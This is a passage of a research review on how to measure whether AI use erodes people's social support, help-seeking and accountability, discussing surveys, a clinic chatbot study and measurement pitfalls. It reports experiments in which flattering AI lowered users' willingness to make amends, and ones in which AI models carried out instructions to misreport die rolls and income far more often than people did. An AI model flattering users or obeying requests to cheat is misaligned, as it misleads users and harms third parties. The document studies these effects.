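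The total is 70 in all three AI scenarios, so it doesn't distinguish them. The useful measures are the share of serious problems that people take to another person and how long they wait to do so. Either figure alone can mislead. Where people take three serious problems only to AI, the typical wait still looks fine, because those who never told another person have no wait to include. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of people who had told someone within a month, three months and a year of the problem starting, and by counting everyone else as still waiting.

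Researchers also have to decide which problems count as serious, and users may not be the best judges. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 43% of the sample were in serious distress by a standard questionnaire, and 28% turned to AI partly because they thought their concern was not serious enough for professional help. An AI's reassurance or alarm could also change how serious a problem seems to the user. A fixed criterion, such as a symptom score above a cut-off or a week off work, is safer. Researchers should also report the number of serious problems, since good early advice might prevent some of them.

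Losing minor contacts still matters, even though it doesn't count as unmet need. Marta's lunches with her colleague began with small questions. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that people who keep taking their troubles to AI may have fewer chances to learn whether others would respond with care. They point to experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help. A fall in minor requests could therefore weaken relationships that people need later, which is best checked with the measures of social support.

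### Does AI replace or postpone care?

Ueda and colleagues asked the 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether they now went more or less often than before they began using AI for the same purpose. Overall, 28% went less often, 57% about the same and 14% more. Among heavy users, 51% went less often. The denominator problem applies here, because some of those who went less often may have needed less care. The most informative group is the 242 people who had moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety at the time of the survey. In this group, 26% went less often and 17% more, so visits fell for more people than they rose, even among those who plausibly needed care.

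But that doesn't show that AI caused the drop. People stop therapy for ordinary reasons, and someone who finished therapy in spring and tried ChatGPT in summer would truthfully answer "less". Of the people no longer in treatment, 35% reported a decline, compared with 16% of those still in it. Among those still in treatment, more had increased their visits (26%) than reduced them. The survey also had no comparison group of people who had seen a professional but didn't use AI.

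In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 71% of participants were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62%), while 31% said they could not afford professional support. This suggests that AI competes with friends and family at least as much as with therapists. For 16% of participants, AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Replacing other support with AI would be most dangerous for this group, but the survey cannot show whether that happened or whether they had no other support to begin with.

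There is even less evidence on whether AI use delays help-seeking. *The Rise of AI Companions* warns that people could take longer to seek help from another person if a chatbot responds inadequately to their distress, and lists this as a question for future research. Neither of the two surveys measured how long people waited.

### A chatbot at the clinic door

The best evidence that AI can strengthen help-seeking comes from NHS Talking Therapies, the English health service's programme for anxiety and depression, which accepts self-referrals. Some of its clinics have a chatbot on their websites, called Limbic Access, that asks people about their eligibility and symptoms and sends the answers to the clinic for a clinician to use in the assessment.

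Habicht and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar services that used web forms and other routes. They counted referrals in the three months before and after each launch, covering about 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 15% in the services with the chatbot and by 6% in the others, which suggests the chatbot added about nine referrals for every 100 earlier ones. The researchers' summary, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, reports larger rises among groups that often face barriers to care, including 29% among ethnic minorities and 179% among non-binary people. The second figure is imprecise because small groups can produce large percentages.

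This is stronger evidence than a survey of users because it uses routine records and a comparison group, and because the services launched the chatbot at different times. But it was not a randomised trial. The services chose to adopt the chatbot, and those that did may also have been trying harder to attract patients in other ways. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic and held shares in it. *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment*, an independent review by Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues (2026), reports the main result as an odds ratio of 1.10 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.13). That interval is probably too narrow because the test treated patients as independent of one another, although only 14 services had adopted the chatbot.

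The comparator also limits what the result can show about ordinary AI use. People who used this chatbot had already reached a clinic's website, and their alternative was mainly a form or a phone call, not a friend. In their comments, patients from gender minorities and bisexual patients were especially likely to value that no human was involved. Some people confide in ChatGPT instead of someone they know for a similar reason, to avoid judgement. But Limbic Access passes patients' disclosures to a clinician, whereas what someone tells a general assistant may never reach another person.

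The share of patients who went on from referral to an assessment did not change detectably compared with the other services, so the extra referrals do not seem to have crowded people out. In a commentary on the study that Wigmore describes, the nursing professor Jacqueline Sin called for research into whether easier access leads to good treatment and outcomes. Limbic's *Conversational AI facilitates mental health assessments* has since reported better recovery rates in 18 services with 58,475 patients, again without randomisation. In July 2025 NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments, approved Limbic Access and a rival for three years in *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information*, on condition that the companies collect more evidence. By then about 40% of Talking Therapies services used Limbic Access. NICE noted that most of the evidence came from the companies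 or from researchers affiliated with them, and that little of it covered what happens to people the services cannot take or refer elsewhere.

### What service records can add

Clinic records date each referral, assessment and treatment session, so researchers don't have to rely on patients remembering whether they go less often than they did two years ago. Many also contain symptom scores, which would show whether patients are arriving in a worse state than before. On their own, worse scores would be ambiguous, because AI could be delaying people from seeking care or helping those with milder symptoms enough that they don't need the clinic.

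Changes in how long people delay seeking help are hard to detect from an average over everyone who reaches a service. Patients in *Effectiveness of General Practitioner Referral Versus Self-Referral Pathways*, a study of online therapy, had had symptoms for ten years on average. Most people with a history that long fell ill well before they could have asked a chatbot about it, so a change of a few months would barely affect the average. It would be better to compare the share who reached a service within a year among people whose symptoms began in 2021 and people whose symptoms began in 2025.

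Health records cannot show how many people might need help, because they leave out everyone who stayed away. Clinical experts told NICE that Talking Therapies assesses and then treats about 670,000 people a year, around 13% of those in the community with anxiety or depression. Researchers need population surveys to estimate the other 87%, ideally with participants' permission to link their answers to their health records.

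Records also don't usually show whether patients turned to AI before seeking care. Clinicians can't rely on patients to volunteer this. In a Belgian student sample, Bernaerts and colleagues found that 35 of 42 AI users with a current or past therapist had not told the therapist about their AI use, although some may have finished therapy before they started using AI. It would help to ask patients at intake whether they had discussed the problem with an AI, when they first did so, and whether the AI had encouraged them to come.

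## Measuring accountability to other people

Accountability is the expectation of having to explain one's conduct to someone whose judgement matters. Marta's sister provides this as well as comfort. If Marta is thinking of lending her savings to a new boyfriend, she knows that her sister will ask why, and she may think again before she calls. In a 1999 review of the research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock included beliefs and feelings among the things a person may have to justify. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, add that the person must expect the judgement to have consequences. Between friends, disappointment may be enough of a consequence, and the friend doesn't have to ask for an explanation as long as the person expects to be asked.

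Guilt differs from felt accountability because people can feel guilty about things that nobody else will discover. Surveillance also differs, because a person on camera may never have to give reasons. Legal responsibility doesn't depend on what a person expects, since a driver who has never thought about liability is still liable. Hall and colleagues describe felt accountability as a state of mind. AI use could therefore change it while a person's formal duties stay the same.

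### How accountability could protect people

People who expect questions about their reasoning may look for its weak points beforehand. According to Lerner and Tetlock, this happens mainly when people learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, and don't know what their audience thinks. People who know the audience's views tend to adopt them, and those who have already decided tend to look for excuses. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountability made people take contrary evidence more seriously, and others in which it made them cling to failing investments. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability nearly always affects decisions, but not always for the better.

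For a systematic review, Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) found 266 experiments on accountability, many of them about auditing, negotiation and management. The experiments are good evidence that accountability changes how people think about a task, but they rarely show whether it helps people through a hard year.

The findings on timing suggest that if Marta has already settled on the loan with an assistant that agrees with her, her sister's questions may come too late to prompt self-criticism and may only make her defensive. An assistant that asked what her sister would say could instead prompt self-criticism. Both are predictions from older research, not findings about AI.

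Accountability may also help people keep going. Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman proposed a model of "supportive accountability" in 2011 to explain why people stick with online health programmes better when they have a human coach. In their model, the coach has to seem trustworthy, well-meaning and expert, and the patient helps to set the expectations. Coaching often improves adherence, but coaches also encourage people and explain things, so the benefit may not come from accountability. The effect of having a sponsor in Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) is hard to isolate for the same reason. A 2020 Cochrane review found that treatments designed to get people into AA led to more abstinence than other established treatments, but members get meetings and friendship as well as a sponsor.

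A friend saying that a plan is a bad idea is the most familiar kind of protection, but it has the least direct evidence. Friends also approve of bad plans. There is much less evidence that accountability protects people than that social support does. Some accountability is also harmful. Hall and colleagues cite studies in which more accountable employees had more job tension, emotional exhaustion and depressed mood. Researchers should therefore check that a particular kind of accountability protects people before treating its decline as a loss.

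### Questionnaires and behaviour

The most commonly used scale of felt accountability, according to Hall and colleagues, has eight items and an alpha of 0.73. One item, "I often have to explain why I do certain things at work", fits the definition well, but no other item directly concerns giving explanations. Others cover how important the respondent's efforts are or how many people's jobs depend on them. When Marta's employer cuts her hours, her score could fall even if she explains herself to her sister as often as before.

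Hall and colleagues also point out that most people say they are accountable when asked, perhaps because it sounds good. They suggest that items could avoid specifying the audience, as in "I am often held accountable to others at work". But this wording has the same problem as "someone" in support scales, because a user might count a chatbot that sends daily reminders about a fitness plan.

Witvliet and colleagues treat accountability as a virtue. Their scale measures how willing people are to answer to others who have a legitimate claim to an explanation, and to act on what they hear. It isn't limited to work, so it suits research on AI users better than a workplace scale would. But a user could stay just as willing to answer to people while fewer of them ask her anything. A study of erosion would need to measure both users' willingness to answer and how many people still ask.

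Behavioural data are harder to collect but measure accountability more directly. As with help-seeking, a simple count of apologies can mislead, because people who quarrel less have less to apologise for.

| Behaviour | Out of how many? | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Apologising or admitting fault | Conflicts in which the user was at fault | Users may misjudge who was at fault |
| Telling a person about a plan before acting | Important decisions | Users may tell only people who always agree |
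| Keeping check-ins with a coach, sponsor or friend | Check-ins arranged | Users may arrange fewer |
| Explaining themselves, as reported by a partner | Times the partner asked | Partners may be biased or stop asking |

### Flattering AI and willingness to make amends

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants. The experiments tested how AI sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) affects people's willingness to accept their part in a conflict.

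In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the writer's actions and then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. One experiment also varied how warm and human-like the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

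The third experiment used real conflicts from participants' lives. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881 who had not experienced anything very similar to the study's example conflicts, such as excluding someone. After attention checks, 800 remained. Each participant discussed their own conflict over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

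All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. A preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that rightness was measured with a single question. Willingness to repair was the average of three questions, on whether participants should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. These three items come from a study of shame. They measure something close to accountability but not accountability itself, because a person could agree with all of them without expecting to answer to anyone.

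The table shows the average rating after an approving AI minus the average after a disapproving one, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where participants already knew the people involved and had their own view of what had happened. In an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. This is the closest the experiments came to measuring behaviour, although nobody was going to receive the messages.

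Neither a warmer style nor the belief that a person had written the reply made a detectable difference to these results. This suggests that a friend who always agrees could do as much damage as a flattering chatbot, though friends may agree less often. Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral group, partly because the team found that people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, willingness to repair averaged about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after approval. Without knowing how participants would have scored had they not talked to an AI, we can't tell whether flattery lowered their willingness, disapproval raised it, or both. The experiments show that the AI's stance affects willingness to make amends, but not that a flattering AI leaves people less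 willing than no AI would.

An apology isn't always a good sign either. The disapproving chatbot had instructions to condemn participants' actions whatever the facts, and some participants may have done little wrong. Someone whose partner mistreats them may already apologise too readily. The imagined conflicts are more informative here, because forum users had at least judged the writer to be at fault.

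The team measured intentions straight after a single exchange and did not check whether anyone later apologised. At the end of the live-chat experiment, participants learned that the researchers had chosen the AI's stance in advance. Telling them was right, but it might have undone the effect a follow-up would have looked for.

### Why another experiment found no increase in blame

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a result that seems to conflict with this. In an additional preregistered study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. After one conversation, participants who used the flattering AI did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

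The choice of model and a dispute between rival laboratories are unlikely explanations, because both teams used GPT-4o and Cheng and Lee worked on both papers. The sample was probably large enough too. The confidence interval in the live-chat experiment implies an effect of roughly 0.26 SD on willingness to repair. If the 1,099 participants were divided evenly between two groups, the study would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size.

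However, the neutral AI was designed to stay impartial and offer several perspectives, whereas the comparison AI in Cheng and colleagues' experiments told people they were wrong. The effects of flattery may simply be closer to those of neutrality than to those of criticism.

The outcomes were different too. Marta could feel more justified after a chat without blaming her sister more, perhaps because she now sees the quarrel as a misunderstanding. She could also understand her sister's point of view and still not want to apologise.

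The comparator is the likelier explanation, because people often took neutral replies as approval. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to a flattering, neutral or disapproving AI, or to none, and measuring rightness, blame, perspective-taking and repair in all four groups. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial had four such groups, but repair was not among its main outcomes. For now, the evidence supports only the conclusion that people are less inclined to make amends after an AI approves of what they did than after it disapproves.

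### Delegation and dishonesty

A person who wants to do something dishonest at work often needs help, and a colleague may refuse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when people can ask a machine instead. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make more money by lying.

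In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the job to a simple program. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to give the program explicit rules and about 50% of those who chose example data to train it. Among people who set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

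The dial let people profit from cheating without spelling out how, so the vagueness of the instruction may matter more than whether a machine received it. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for a person and for an AI. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and people to declare 85.0%.

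The bigger difference was in compliance, as human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. This is some of the best evidence that other people's objections can prevent wrongdoing, although the people in these experiments were strangers, not friends. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, and current models may refuse more often. Even in these older models, adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions greatly reduced cheating.

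*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated their choices in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough. The paper also cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when interacting with a machine as with another person, which suggests that a human audience can discourage cheating. All these experiments used single tasks with small stakes, so they cannot show whether someone who delegates work to AI for a year becomes less honest or feels less answerable to colleagues.

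### What a repeated measure would need

A repeated measure should follow particular conflicts and decisions, because people tend to answer general questions about accountability in ways that flatter themselves. Each month, for example, researchers could ask a participant about her most serious disagreement and her most important decision. They would record whom she told, whether she told an AI first, and whether she had made up her mind before she spoke to a person. A month later they would ask what she did, to avoid counting an intention to apologise as an apology. With everyone's consent, they could also ask the other person involved.

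Users can't be the only judges of when they were at fault, because AI might change that judgement. Suppose Marta has four quarrels in January and four in December, and is partly to blame for all of them. In January she accepts blame for all four and apologises for three. In December, after months with a flattering assistant, she accepts blame for only one and apologises for it. Her apology rate has risen from 75% to 100% of the quarrels she accepts blame for, but fallen from 75% to 25% of those she was partly to blame for. Independent raters who don't know how much AI she uses could judge fault from both sides' accounts.

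The surveys could also produce the accountability they are meant to measure. If Marta knows that a researcher will ask next month whether she apologised, she has a new person to answer to and may behave better. Researchers can check for this by randomly assigning some participants to complete only the first and last surveys and comparing their final answers with those of people who answered every month.

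## Telling real change from change in the scores

Suppose Marta fills in the 12-item ISEL in January and again in December, and her score for perceived support falls from 28 to 22. She may have lost support, but she may also have answered on a bad day or given the answers she thought the researchers hoped to find. A score of 28 in both months wouldn't prove that her support had stayed the same, either.

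### Random error

Nobody answers a questionnaire in exactly the same way twice. The reliable change index is the smallest change in one person's score that random error would rarely produce. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a distress questionnaire for stroke patients, describes the usual version, which comes from the psychologists Jacobson and Truax:

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability)

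Suppose scores on Marta's scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 6 points and a retest reliability of 0.8. The random error in a single score then has an SD of 6 × √0.2, or about 2.7 points. The change between two scores includes the error in both, so its error has an SD of 2.7 × √2, or about 3.8 points. If someone's support hasn't changed, their two scores will differ by less than 1.96 × 3.8, or about 7.4 points, 95% of the time. Marta's six-point fall is therefore within the range expected from random error alone.

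The index misses many real changes. If everyone in a study truly lost five points of support, only about one in four would show a fall of more than 7.4. It also flags some changes that are only random error. Among 1,000 people whose support had not changed, about 25 would score as reliably worse and 25 as reliably better, so a count of users who "deteriorated" means little without the count of those who improved. Random error affects averages much less. In a group of 400, it would rarely shift the average change by more than 0.4 points, which is why a trial can detect an effect far too small to see in any one person.

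The result also depends on which measure of reliability goes into the formula. *Developing an Emotion- and Memory-Processing Group Intervention for PTSD with complex features* uses retest reliability, but other researchers use Cronbach's alpha. With an alpha of 0.9, the threshold drops to 5.3 points and Marta's fall counts as reliable. Alpha doesn't count day-to-day differences in mood as error, so it sets the threshold too low for a study of lasting change. Retest reliability over several months sets it too high, because it counts real changes in people's lives as error. A retest after about two weeks is a reasonable compromise. Researchers can also survey people twice in January and twice in December and average each pair. This lowers the threshold from 7.4 to 5.3 points if the errors are independent, which they won't be if a low mood lasts through both surveys in a pair.

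### Regression to the mean

People are more likely to join a study of loneliness, or download a companion chatbot, when they feel unusually lonely. Some are always that lonely, but others are having a bad month, so on average the group will feel less lonely later even without help.

The size of the fall depends on the correlation between scores on the two occasions. If people start 1.5 SD above the average and the correlation is 0.7, their expected later score is 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05 SD above it. On a loneliness scale with an average of 40 and an SD of 10, the group would drop from 55 to 50.5 with no treatment. That drop is 0.45 SD, more than four times the 0.10 SD effect on loneliness in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. If researchers gave these people a chatbot and had no comparison group, they would credit the chatbot with the whole improvement. People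 who join a study when their social lives are unusually good will, on average, score worse later, and researchers could blame AI for that decline.

Random assignment solves the problem of regression to the mean, because both groups start equally high and fall equally far. Matching users with non-users who have the same score doesn't solve it, because each group drifts back towards its own average. Suppose chatbot users average 50 on a loneliness scale and non-users 40, and a researcher picks people who score 55 from each population. If the users then fall to 53.5 and the non-users to 50.5, the users will look three points lonelier even though the chatbot had no effect.

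Without a randomised comparison, researchers can select people on one score and measure change from a second score taken a few weeks later. This removes the effect of short-lived dips, such as a bad day, but not of those that last a year. If scores correlate at 0.7 a month apart and 0.5 a year apart, people selected for scoring 1.5 SD worse than average will average 1.05 SD worse at the second survey, a month later, and 0.75 SD worse a year after selection. Their scores will therefore still improve by 0.3 SD after the second survey without any help.

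### Does the scale still measure the same thing?

Measurement invariance means that a scale measures the same thing in the same way across groups or dates. Researchers test for it by modelling the answer to each question:

item = intercept + loading × factor + error

The factor is whatever the scale is supposed to measure, such as support from people. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from how answers to different items rise and fall together. An item's loading is how much the answer rises for each extra unit of the factor, and its intercept is the expected answer when the factor is zero.

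Suppose an item about having someone to turn to is rated from 0 to 3, with an intercept of 0.5 and a loading of 0.25. A person with 8 units of human support would answer 0.5 + 0.25 × 8 = 2.5 on average. A year later, their human support has halved to 4, but they now also think of a chatbot when they answer, which raises the intercept to 1.5. Their expected answer is still 1.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5.

The loading can change too. If a chatbot is always there to turn to, people's answers may hardly depend on their friends any more. With a loading of 0.05 and an intercept of 2.1, people with 8 and 4 units of human support would answer 2.5 and 2.3, whereas their answers used to differ by a full point.

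Researchers compare the two dates in three steps, adding a restriction each time and checking whether the model still fits the answers.

| Test | What must be equal at both dates | What a pass allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which factor | Moving on to the next test |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing how support relates to other things, such as stress |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Comparing average scores |

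In the first example above, the item would pass the metric test but fail the scalar one, and in the second it would fail the metric test. A metric failure matters for buffering because if an item becomes less sensitive to human support, support can seem to have stopped protecting people when only the way they answer the questionnaire has changed. The configural test would fail if, for example, the "special person" items of the MSPSS split into a group about people and a group about AI.

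If only one or two items fail, researchers can let those items vary and base the comparison on the rest, an approach called partial invariance. This assumes that the remaining items are sound, which the statistics cannot fully establish. If people start counting a chatbot in every item, and all the intercepts rise to match, the change will look like a real increase in support and the scale will pass the tests. The tests can also miss a serious shift in a small sample or flag a trivial one in a very large sample. They are worth running on any repeated scale, but they can't replace asking people whom or what they had in mind when they answered.

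### When people's standards change

In 1979 Howard and colleagues evaluated a programme designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet told interviewers that the programme had helped them. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* recounts that the researchers suspected participants had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic, which they called response shift.

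*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes three forms of response shift, and AI use could plausibly produce all of them. Recalibration is a change in the standard. In January, Marta rates how well her sister understands her as 6 out of 7. After a year with an assistant that seems to understand everything immediately, she gives her sister a 5, though her sister understands her as well as before. Reconceptualisation is a change in what the words mean to her. If she comes to think that being understood means being agreed with, and her sister now listens less but also argues less, the rating could stay at 6 while the understanding declines. Reprioritisation is a change in what matters most to her. She might start to care more about how quickly people reply, and so become less satisfied with her friends overall without changing her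 opinion of anything they do.

The closest evidence from AI comes from the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Participants who discussed their problems with a flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used a neutral AI. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and the researchers concluded that the shift was "perceptual rather than behavioral". This is consistent with recalibration but doesn't prove it, because time spent together doesn't measure how the conversations went, and some may really have got worse. If the flattering AI had raised people's standard for being understood, they should also have felt less understood by other people, but there was no clear sign of that (the difference was 0.08 SD, which could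 be due to chance).

Whether a shift like this counts as an error depends on the question. Marta's higher standard misleads researchers who want to know whether her sister gives her less support. But it is relevant to whether Marta will keep calling her sister, because it may be what discourages her from calling.

Howard and colleagues' remedy was the then-test. At the end of the study, people rate how things are now and use the same standard to rate how things were at the start. Marta rated her sister 6 in January and rates her 5 now. If she now also gives her sister a 5 for January, the one-point fall came from a change in her standard. The method relies on her remembering January accurately, though, and people who believe that AI has harmed their relationships may remember the past as better than it was.

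Researchers can instead use a written description of a conversation between two friends as a fixed point. If Marta rates the same description 6 in January and 5 in December, her standard has probably risen, provided she judges the people in the description by the same standard as her sister. Researchers can also add questions that require less judgement. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* notes that response shift mainly affects measures in which people rate an experience against an internal standard. The number of people Marta confided in last week is much less affected, although she still has to decide what counts as confiding.

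### Ceilings and floors

The maximum MSPSS score is 84, so someone who already scores 84 cannot score higher after making a close friend. Someone with more support than the scale can measure could also lose a friend and still score 84. This limit can bias a study even when the average score is well below the maximum. The neutral group in the flattery trial averaged 5.70 out of 7, which left 1.3 points of room to improve and 4.7 to get worse, so strengthening is harder to detect than erosion.

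A floor on the questionnaire's scores can also make a promotive effect look like buffering. Suppose each confidant lowers distress by one point however stressful the year is, which is a purely promotive effect. In a quiet year, people with no confidants have a true distress level of 10 and people with three have 7. In a hard year, the levels are 26 and 23. If the lowest possible score is 10, both groups score 10 in the quiet year but still differ by three points in the hard one, so support seems to help only under stress.

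The best remedy is to add harder questions, such as whether anyone would come over at three in the morning, and to pilot them with well-supported people. However, the new scores can't be compared with those from older studies unless researchers also keep the original questions. Statistical models can estimate what scores would have been without the scale's upper limit, but the estimates depend on an assumption about how people are distributed above it.

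### Being asked again and again

Blozis (2024), in *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data*, describes a pattern in which people answer more extremely at the first interview than at later ones. If a group's loneliness scores over four surveys are 45, 43, 43 and 43, and people got a chatbot after the first survey, the chatbot would seem to have lowered loneliness by two points, even if the drop came only from this pattern.

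People also answer faster, and sometimes more carelessly, when surveys are repeated. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, report that response times fell by 32% over a week in which 706 US adults answered up to 42 sets of questions. In another study they cite, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 surveys. Repetition can also change how people interpret a question. People who repeatedly answered questions about anxiety developed a higher threshold for calling themselves anxious. However, *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* found no systematic rise or fall in people's reported emotions over seven days of repeated questions.

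Researchers can treat the first survey as practice and start measuring from the second. A comparison group on the same schedule is better, because a shift that affects both groups equally cancels out. In the flattery trial, everyone who talked to an AI answered questions after each of 12 conversations and every week, so the comparison between the flattering and neutral AI is sound in this respect. The group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, so any difference between that group and the others could come from the AI, from three weeks of questions about participants' personal lives, or from both.

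### Guessing what the researchers want

In the 1960s, the psychologist Martin Orne noticed how eager participants were to help. As *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* explains, he thought they tried to be a "good subject" by working out what the researchers hoped to find and supplying it. Someone paid to give up AI and asked every day how many people they have talked to can easily guess what the study is about.

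Participants who guess what a study is expected to find may change their responses less than psychologists feared. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, told some of 2,252 online participants, chosen at random, what result the researchers expected. In one experiment, participants decided how much of a dollar to share with a stranger. Of those told that the researchers expected generosity, 57% believed that this was the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those told nothing. Yet the two groups gave similar amounts, averaging 35 and 32 cents respectively. Across the three experiments, responses were 0.07 SD higher when participants were told that the researchers expected higher ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier meta-analysis, mostly of students in laboratories, had found a difference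 of 0.21.

Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand alone is unlikely to explain effects larger than 0.20 SD, but many effects in AI research are smaller than that. In the deactivation trial, giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD and raised social support by the same amount, so this evidence can't rule out demand as an explanation. The evidence also comes from tasks that take a few minutes, which don't show how people behave after two weeks of effort. The trial asked the comparison group to give up AI for one day, partly so that both groups would have similar expectations. It also found no clear effect on mood or general well-being, where eager participants might have reported improvements too. Both points make demand less likely, but participants could still have guessed that the study was about social contact.

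Hiding the purpose works best when everyone uses an AI. Participants in the flattery trial didn't know which version they had, but people who lose access to ChatGPT will always know it. Researchers can ask people at the end what they thought the study was testing, although a correct guess doesn't show that the guess affected their answers. They can also tell some participants to expect an improvement and others a decline, and see how much this changes the results. Phone records are harder to distort than ratings, but if Marta calls her sister because she thinks the researchers would like her to, the log will show a real call that had nothing to do with AI.

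### Reported use and logged use

Errors in measuring AI use can be as damaging as errors in measuring support. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 66 comparisons of self-reported and software-logged media use, nearly all of them about phones or social media. The average correlation was 0.38. Only three of 49 average estimates came within 5% of the logged figure, and the rest were evenly split between overestimates and underestimates. Scores on questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25, so a score for dependence on AI is a poor guide to how much someone uses it.

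Random errors in reported use make its correlations with other measures look weaker. If the true correlation between chatbot use and loneliness is 0.30, and reported use correlates at 0.38 with actual use, a survey would find a correlation of about 0.11 (0.30 × 0.38). But the errors may not be random. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared self-reported and tracked use in 495 adolescents. Their own estimates of social media use over the past year had a weak link with symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, but tracked use did not. If unhappy people overestimate their use, a survey can find a link between reported use and symptoms even when actual use is unrelated to them.

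There is less evidence about chatbots. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis (Voncken, 2025), compared survey answers from 24 people with ChatGPT histories from a group of 24. The amount of use looked similar, but the logs contained far more one-line prompts than people described and covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey answers. The groups were small and the answers weren't linked to individual histories, so this is only weak evidence that people forget their brief exchanges.

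The deactivation trial also has both measures. Two weeks after it ended, people who had given up AI for a fortnight reported spending 0.43 SD less time on it than the comparison group. The ChatGPT records that 326 of them shared showed no significant difference. The estimate from the records was too imprecise to rule out a drop of that size, so the mismatch doesn't show that people exaggerated.

Logs are usually the better measure of how much people use AI. Where there are no logs, it helps to ask about a recent, definite period. The adolescents' estimates for the past year averaged 1.44 hours a day, against 1.64 in the tracking data, but when researchers asked again after the tracking period, the average was 1.63. Logs are also incomplete, since a ChatGPT history won't include what someone asked Claude or typed into a friend's account. And people who share their logs differ from those who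 don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, the 237 users who donated their Character.AI chats tended to have used it for longer, to disclose more about themselves and to be single, while people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically, but that works only to the extent that they measured what made people willing to share.

### Asking people what caused the change

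A simpler approach is to ask people directly whether AI has displaced their friends. In *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, Xiao (2026) surveyed 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a companion chatbot in the past three months. Seven items measured "self-attributed offline social displacement", including one that asked whether respondents had cut back on arranging to meet people because they often chatted with AI.

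People who used companion AI more also reported more displacement that they blamed on AI, with a correlation of 0.44. But AI use had a correlation of only −0.11 with how often people said they met friends or family in person, which was a separate survey question. AI use therefore accounted for about 20% of the variation in reported displacement and about 1% of the variation in reported in-person contact.

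Part of the larger figure comes from the wording. To agree with the item about meeting people, a respondent has to chat with AI often, have cut back on meetings, and believe that the first caused the second. Someone who rarely uses AI can hardly agree, however few friends they see, so the wording itself creates a link between the item and AI use. Xiao acknowledges this overlap and warns against treating the result as proof that AI reduced contact. The survey also found that self-attributed displacement accounted for about a third of the link between AI use and loneliness, but that result has the same problem.

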